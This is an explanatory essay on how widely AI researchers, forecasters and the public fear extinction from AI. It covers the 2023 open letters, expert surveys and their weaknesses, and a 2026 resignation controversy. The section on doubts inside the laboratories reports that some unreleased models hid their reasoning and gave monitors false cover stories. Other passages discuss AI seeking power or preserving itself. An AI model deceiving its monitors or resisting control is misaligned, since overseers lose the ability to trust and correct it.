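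Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter, as did Selman, who had helped run the Asilomar panel, and Conitzer, who in 2016 had described his colleagues' hostility to Bostrom. But few people at the leading laboratories signed, as Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

Many signatories did not agree with the letter they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic outlook of parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The contributors had signed mainly to urge developers, regulators and the public to be cautious. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics,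 thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being careful. The contributors' own fears included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Still, the answers show that a signature on the letter is not reliable evidence of worry about extinction. People could sign for different reasons because the letter included questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control of civilisation.

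### The Statement on AI Risk

The next statement, in 2023, was only about extinction. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger told Canada's parliament that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of Krueger's time in the field, that researchers had feared discussing it would hurt their careers, and that Krueger had initiated the statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, reports in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that it wrote the text. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed the idea and the centre drafted and published it.

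| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Length | About two pages | 22 words |
| Request | A six-month pause, then audits and regulation | That reducing extinction risk be a global priority |
| Signatures | 27,565 by 5 May | More than 350 at release, later more than 500 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None | All three |

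The names are more informative than the totals, which are not comparable because the institute collected signatures from the general public while the centre published mainly those of experts and notable figures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Ilya Sutskever, a scientist who worked on every version of GPT. Some signatories were security researchers, including Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, and Schneier, who soon regretted signing.

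Hendrycks told Roose that the centre kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies. Each extra demand in a letter loses some supporters. If each of ten proposals put off one supporter in ten, independently, only about 35% would accept all ten. Vardi's signature shows that people sometimes sign a letter without accepting all of it, but Hinton's behaviour fits the pattern. He saw no chance of a pause, because China would not join one, and he signed the statement but not the pause letter.

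The statement was also easier to sign because it committed nobody to anything. Signers of the pause letter were asking laboratories to stop their most important work while they were racing one another. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement left out what the risks were, how severe they were, how to address them and who should be responsible. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of how worried the signers were.

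But the statement could still show researchers who worried in private that others shared their concern. If every worried researcher stays silent for fear of ridicule, each will conclude that nobody else is worried. Signing at the same time means nobody has to be the first to speak publicly. Organisers showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached employees of the major laboratories. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers".

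Hendrycks and Krueger both wanted the statement to succeed, so their word alone is not conclusive. But in April 2023 Krueger was still asking, in *Facing AI extinction*, why more experts did not speak up about the risk. Within two months hundreds of researchers and executives had done so, and they were probably not all persuaded in that time. Krueger also thought that many researchers did not know the arguments for the risk. One of these arguments was that plenty of people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone.

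### Marketing and donors

Critics suspected that the companies had other motives. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote in a tweet quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Others suspected that the companies wanted regulation that would hold back competitors. This suspicion had some basis, since Altman supported government licences for makers of the largest models, and OpenAI could probably obtain one more easily than a small company could. Yet when the European Union drafted its own rules, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe, then partly withdrew the threat. Musk signed the pause letter, and within a few months the press reported that he was founding a new AI organisation. According to TIME, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter warned that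 this would increase competition and leave less time for safety.

These motives cannot explain why researchers became worried, though they may explain some of what executives said. Good and Wiener warned of the danger in the 1960s, and Krueger was arguing with colleagues in 2013, before companies had chatbots to sell. The pause letter came mostly from people outside the laboratories, and the pause would have delayed the laboratories' work by six months. Bengio worked at a university, and Hinton left Google partly to speak freely, although he also said he wanted to praise Google's conduct more credibly.

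None of Meta's leaders signed, though the company had a reason to join in if warnings about extinction were simply good advertising. But Meta was sharing model weights with outside researchers, which licensing might have restricted, so it may also have stayed silent out of self-interest. Commercial interest most plausibly explains which remedies companies preferred once they had acknowledged the risk. Their leaders proposed licences and international cooperation, and kept training larger models.

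The explanation based on donors is stronger, but it covers a different part of the history. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and some of its donors paid for AI safety work long before most researchers took an interest. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, and that specialised funds distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The pause letter cites the report Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy.

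Donors kept the arguments in circulation for years. Without their money, fewer people would have developed those arguments, and perhaps nobody would have organised the letters. But most machine-learning researchers remained uninterested during those years, so the money does not explain why they changed their minds when they did. Language models fit the timing much better.

### Why LeCun and others did not move

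LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, was looking at the same models but signed neither text. He called the warnings "AI doomism" and argued that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself. Hinton's example of the baby responds to this argument, because the baby does not need an innate desire for power to find control useful. Thorstad asked whether an AI system would pursue control at people's expense, and a chatbot's skill with language does not settle that question.

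This helps explain why the three reacted differently. Hinton already accepted that control would be difficult, and Bengio had understood Russell's argument, so both mainly had to change their forecasts. LeCun had also doubted that people would let an existential threat develop, and a shorter forecast gave him no reason to change that view.

Ng still thought the problem was too distant to be a priority, though by 2023 he reportedly put it about fifty years away, much closer than he had suggested in 2015. Other sceptics whom Roose describes considered the technology too immature to pose an existential threat and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. Many AI ethics researchers thought companies had exaggerated the pace of progress, and some dismissed AGI as science fiction or a scam. The claim that AI is too immature has since become much harder to defend, but LeCun's doubts about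 self-preservation do not depend on how capable the models are.

### Doubts inside the laboratories

By late 2026, some AI company employees were worried about systems that already existed. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

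Public evidence showed that the models were extremely capable. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Sacks's verdict of the previous year now looked mistaken.

Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate was real and involved both companies, but not what share of employees held these doubts, because alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter and some of the sources may not have been employees. Someone who doubts that a model is safe to release also doesn't necessarily expect extinction. An employee might fear misuse, such as criminals using the model to break into computers. Outsiders could not test the models to check the descriptions of them.

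The suspicion of marketing applies here too, since "too powerful to release" flatters a product and Anthropic had recently listed its shares on the stock market. But the sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees called their executives out of touch, which is bad publicity. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had already publicly posted a warning from an essay by Amodei, its chief executive, that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Because the employee was named, the post is better evidence of concern inside the company than any of the anonymous remarks, though it also doesn't show how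 many colleagues agreed.

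## How many AI researchers expect a real chance of extinction?

Surveys give a better idea of how many AI researchers fear extinction than open letters and anonymous remarks to reporters, which show only that some do. In the largest survey that asked for a probability, in 2023, more than half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would end in human extinction or something about as bad. In an even larger survey, only 3.4% named existential risk as their biggest worry. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can see a real chance of extinction and still worry more about something else.

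### Surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was the third in a series that began in 2016. Each time, the group wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. It drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and on six venues in 2023, when its emails reached 18,459 working addresses. The group kept the invitation vague so that opinions about risk would not affect who took part. It also paid each participant $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate.

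For the main question, researchers assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the answers over the years.

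| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence had an even chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

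The median estimate stayed at 5% for seven years, but estimates became more spread out. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) found that the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

Fewer researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2023 than in 2022, even though researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years closer. ChatGPT, GPT-4, both open letters and Hinton's departure from Google all came between the two surveys. Part of the fall may only reflect who finished the survey. In 2022, 27% of participants gave up before the end, compared with 5% in 2023, and those who gave up may have been less worried than the rest. Still, these figures don't support the usual story that the events of 2023 frightened the typical researcher.

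The typical respondent already gave 5% in 2016, when the subject was still unwelcome in conversation at conferences. This fits Hendrycks's account, in which many people were privately concerned before they said so, better than it fits the idea that many researchers changed their minds. The 5% may also just be what people write down when asked about an alarming possibility they have hardly considered. Support for safety research did clearly grow, although the survey defined it broadly enough to include work on making models easier to interpret.

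These surveys are now dated. The group ran a fourth in 2024, and AI Impacts said in the *FAQ* on its methods that the results would come out "soon", but they do not seem to have been published. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for what researchers think. That study asked 241 language models the same question, and the 10% in its title is their estimate. Language models learn from what people have written, including articles about these surveys, so their answers can't replace a new survey of researchers.

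### Four ways of asking

"Extremely bad" could cover outcomes less bad than extinction, so AI Impacts also asked each participant one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| Event whose probability they estimated (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
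| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The first event, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But the mismatch suggests that respondents used 5% and 10% to give the same rough answer, something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

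The median is also easy to misread. AI Impacts points out that it does not mean 5% of researchers expect extinction. Nor does it mean that researchers agree on 5%, and a headline that reports only the median leaves out most of their disagreement. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 17%, which is close to what the first direct question produced.

None of the questions separates extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts counts this among the survey's main weaknesses. It thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, because some participants wrote in other catastrophes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The figures therefore measure existential risk in the broad sense, and saying that "researchers see a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" overstates the result.

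### Objections to the surveys

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had once asked what experiment could test for an intelligence explosion, received an invitation to the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts.

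Dietterich is right about the question with five outcomes. It assumes that such machines exist, so someone who thinks they are impossible could answer 20% and still see no danger. The three direct questions don't make that assumption, though, and their medians were the same or higher. AI Impacts has a weaker reply to his broader complaint that the survey concentrates on how much to worry. It says that half of the participants answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction, but the other half did not.

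Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told Scientific American that at least one survey ought to find out whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. Both points seem fair, since a questionnaire that takes about 16 minutes can collect impressions from thousands of people but not risk analyses.

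Non-response is potentially a much bigger problem. About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not answer. If all of them considered the risk negligible, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would fall from 38% of respondents to about 6% of everyone contacted. That assumption is absurdly extreme, but it shows how much the result could depend on the views of people who did not answer.

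Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was one of them. She doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work, and she suspected that the people who do are more junior or keener to be heard. She was partly right, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But their opinions were much the same: 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. The figure was 56% for those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% for those with at least 20 years in their field. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. That objection has no good answer, since many ethics researchers reject the extinction worry and would probably have lowered the numbers.

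In response to concerns about non-response, AI Impacts argues that a 15% response rate is reasonable for a survey sent to about 20,000 people. Based on one analysis of other surveys, the expected rate would be around 10%. It also argues that few participants can have been campaigners, since only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and that few people quit after seeing the questions. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them had answered zero, the share giving at least 5% would have dropped from 58% to 49%, a noticeable drop that would not have changed the overall result much.

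Worried activists probably did not produce the headline figure, because respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. But their answers also suggest that a good part of the headline figure reflects very little thinking.

Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk. AI Impacts answers that such money was easy to get without pleasing anyone, and that much of it was paid to participants to reduce bias. Neither argument would persuade a determined sceptic. More importantly, the questions and anonymised data are public, so a sceptic can check them for bias.

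People who write "5%" may also mean something far smaller. Members of the public can give drastically lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right for most researchers, though no one has tested whether seeing other odds first would lower their estimates too.

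Dietterich's last objection was that most participants are not carefully analysing risk, and the group largely concedes it. The forecasts that events have since tested were not impressive. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that participants expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human input. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, only three years later, though the question was about AI working alone. Researchers who misjudge the speed of AI may also misjudge its danger, but we can't infer from this error whether they overestimate or underestimate it.

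People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. As AI Impacts says, even researchers' rough guesses are enough to refute that. Those guesses don't establish that the risk is 5% or any other figure.

### What worries researchers most

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey by a University College London team. The team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

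| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Security | 1.2% |

Karanam calls this a corrective to the media's interest in extinction, and answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not". But researchers who name something else as their greatest worry may still worry about extinction. If 100 researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance, and gave AI-made misinformation an 80% chance of seriously damaging elections, all 100 might well name misinformation as their main worry. The median estimate for extinction would then be 5%, and the share naming it as their main worry would be zero.

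People do not usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. For example, a driver with a bad back may think more about the back than about a fatal crash. Perhaps even a 5% chance of extinction should rank first, since extinction is so much worse than a corrupted election.

The two surveys' results are quite similar where they overlap. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh of the eleven by the share who chose "extreme". The survey behind the 5% headline therefore already showed that most researchers put nearer harms first.

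The 3.4% for existential risk is also somewhat narrow, because the team had separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, and probably less, because the team put some answers in more than one category. The sample may also be less representative than the one from 2023. AI Impacts, a rival, puts the survey's response rate at 4% and notes that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

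Researchers named malicious use by criminals and other bad actors more often than anything else, but hardly any mentioned security. Most were evidently thinking of attackers using AI systems rather than of attacks on the systems themselves, which are the traditional concern of security research.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Some researchers have spent years on the arguments for existential risk and others barely know them, which may explain why they disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

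Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people believed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The split closely resembles the disagreement between Bostrom and LeCun over the third step of the four-step argument.

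These tendencies overlap. Of all participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the risk is real but smaller than the most outspoken people claim.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name, although it is central to the argument. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well, 15% believed that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the others.

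Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true of some people, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" statement was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and people who find the first few arguments silly tend to stop reading. Although there were only about ten safety researchers, they know the vocabulary and are worried, so they may account for much of the correlation by themselves.

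Field tried to separate these explanations with an experiment. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on misaligned goals, one of two other warnings about technology, or an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed after any of them. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect Russell's excerpt to have had some effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 per text, so the experiment would have missed all but a large effect. The excerpt was also too short to present much of the argument.

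Far more exposure to the arguments did not change people's estimates much either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and had them work through it together. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. By the end the sceptics knew the arguments well, so unfamiliarity does not explain their scepticism.

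The 2023 survey found a similar correlation. Grace and colleagues report that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median chance of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% among those who had thought little about it, but they note that concern may be what leads people to think about it. One of their tables shows a far wider gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome a more than 10% chance. That table probably contains an error, because those two groups alone would account for nearly everyone in the survey who gave such an answer, leaving almost nobody among the many people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount.

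### What forecasters and other experts estimate

Skilled forecasters might estimate the risk more accurately than AI researchers. Hadshar describes a tournament on existential risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Participants had to defend their estimates to one another, in a process meant to reward accuracy. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

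It's not clear whether superforecasters or AI experts are more reliable on this question. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, where they could learn from their mistakes, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. AI experts know the technology better, but some chose their field because they were already worried about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a 2025 round, only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, and more of the experts worked at policy think tanks than in any other kind of job. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers collected from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate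 estimates under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The median expert estimate was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 under slow AI progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% under rapid progress. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the median by 2100 was 15% under rapid progress, so experts expected AI to be the century's main danger in that scenario. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe.

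Experts' answers depend heavily on the size of the disaster. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The University of Queensland (2026) reported on a late-2025 study of 272 AI experts, in which 18 of 24 types of risk were each rated more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years without further action. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy and civil rights, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which would fall far short of extinction.

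People who work on existential risk give the highest estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on the subject surveyed the leaders and thinkers they had invited, and 59 agreed to have their answers made public. Their median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, their mean was 34%, and the lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among conference authors. The group is self-selected, since people rarely devote a career to a danger they consider negligible, and one attendee complained that the guest list favoured a particular circle within the field. The 25% median therefore shows how worried the movement's leaders are but is little help in judging whether that level of worry is justified. Several participants also said that most of their probability was on disempowerment rather than death.

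| Group | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |
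| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

Only some of these rows are comparable, because the questions covered different outcomes. The 2026 panel's question included a war or plague that killed a billion people, if AI caused it, but the tournament's did not. The question put to the conference authors, unlike the panel's, included a peaceful and permanent loss of control. The conference authors and the summit attendees answered nearly the same question, as did the two groups in the tournament, and in both pairs the groups' answers differ greatly.

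The idea that experts took the risk seriously also predates these surveys. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and found that they expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. Other surveys of researchers have produced lower or vaguer results than those of AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019, with 524 participants, in which the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In another, from 2022, 36% of 327 researchers who work on language agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

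### How common the worry is, and how strong

Evidence from 2023 suggests that many people who publish at the main AI conferences believe the risk is more than negligible. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least 10%. Non-response could have inflated these shares, but the belief would be rare only if non-respondents held it far less often than respondents.

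Most researchers do not act or talk as though they believed in a 5% chance of human extinction, a risk that most fields would consider intolerable. Their other answers show why the number should not be taken at face value. In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed participants Russell's argument that a highly capable system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

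The researchers were also divided about slowing down. 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. More than half (55%) believed that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Some of those who gave extinction a 5% chance must therefore have thought that the public was worrying for the wrong reasons.

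The researchers most doubted the step in the argument about AI seeking power. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Respondents were still far from dismissing the possibility, but the result suggests that many researchers who accept that AI systems may end up with the wrong goals are not convinced that this would lead to a struggle for control.

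The median was 5% among researchers in both universities and industry. Region mattered a little more. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in Europe or North America, which suggests that the worry is not just a Californian one. The largest differences by far are between people who work on AI risk professionally and professional forecasters.

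## How did the worry reach the public, and how deep does it go?

Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry about AI ending humanity, but few treat it as an urgent problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

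### Letters, a scenario and a book

In 2023, Hinton's departure from Google, the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk gave journalists eminent scientists to quote on extinction, while millions of people were trying ChatGPT. Public concern about AI in general also rose that year. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share has changed little since, and was 52% again in June 2026.

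Worry about extinction has been less steady. In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a smaller poll that November, 43% were (YouGov, 2023). The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, so any impression the 2023 news made had partly worn off.

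In 2025, people who feared extinction from AI began to address the public directly. In April, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence. It has two endings, and in one of them AI systems kill almost everyone. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title summarizes its argument. Campaign groups, including the Future of Life Institute, also funded online video creators to explain the risk to their audiences.

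It is hard to tell how much difference any of this made. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race rose again after March 2025, which fits the timing of *AI 2027*, but AI models were also improving quickly in those months. Fear of unemployment is a less likely cause, because the share of people who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell over the same period.

### The week of 8 September 2026

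On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

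That was the first of seven posts. In the third, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who chose sensible words for the press expressed fear in private. In later posts, he described Anthropic's staff as trapped in a race because they trusted nobody else to behave responsibly, and suggested that the solution might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

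Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that developers believed their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

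Much of the coverage blurred the differences between these claims. Coxon and Marks described what developers believe and said only that the catastrophe could happen. Hubinger gave his own estimate, with a deadline of about 2036 rather than 2030. None of them said that extinction was likely, though Hubinger's figure is far above the 5% that the median conference author gave in 2023 for a whole century.

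*I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. But a view means little more than that a post appeared on someone's screen. Coxon's post about AI killing everyone had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September, by which time the first post had passed 100 million. Many people must have learned of the extinction claim from news reports, or from arguments about Hubinger's reply, rather than from Coxon.

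Coxon had revealed no secret, as he acknowledged, according to Gizmodo. Lichtenberg explains the size of the reaction by pointing to existing public anger about data centres. Public opinion turned against the centres in polls in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September about 71% or more of Americans opposed having one built nearby. Paddo thinks it mattered more that people still employed at the companies publicly agreed with Coxon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and on 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

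Anger about data centres cannot be the whole explanation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter in July, when that anger was already strong, and Lichtenberg notes that it drew no comparable political response. But the signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, and that request is much easier to ignore than a warning from the head of a safety team that AI could kill everybody. paddo's explanation is therefore more convincing, although luck probably played a part too. Lichtenberg also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of people who saw Coxon's warning doesn't show whether it was right.

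Some people suspected a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many took Hubinger's reply for a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Coxon's finances do not support the suspicion. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still held OpenAI equity, but the ban he suggested would hardly raise its value. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so the coverage was partly planned, but people who resign publicly to make a point often arrange that.

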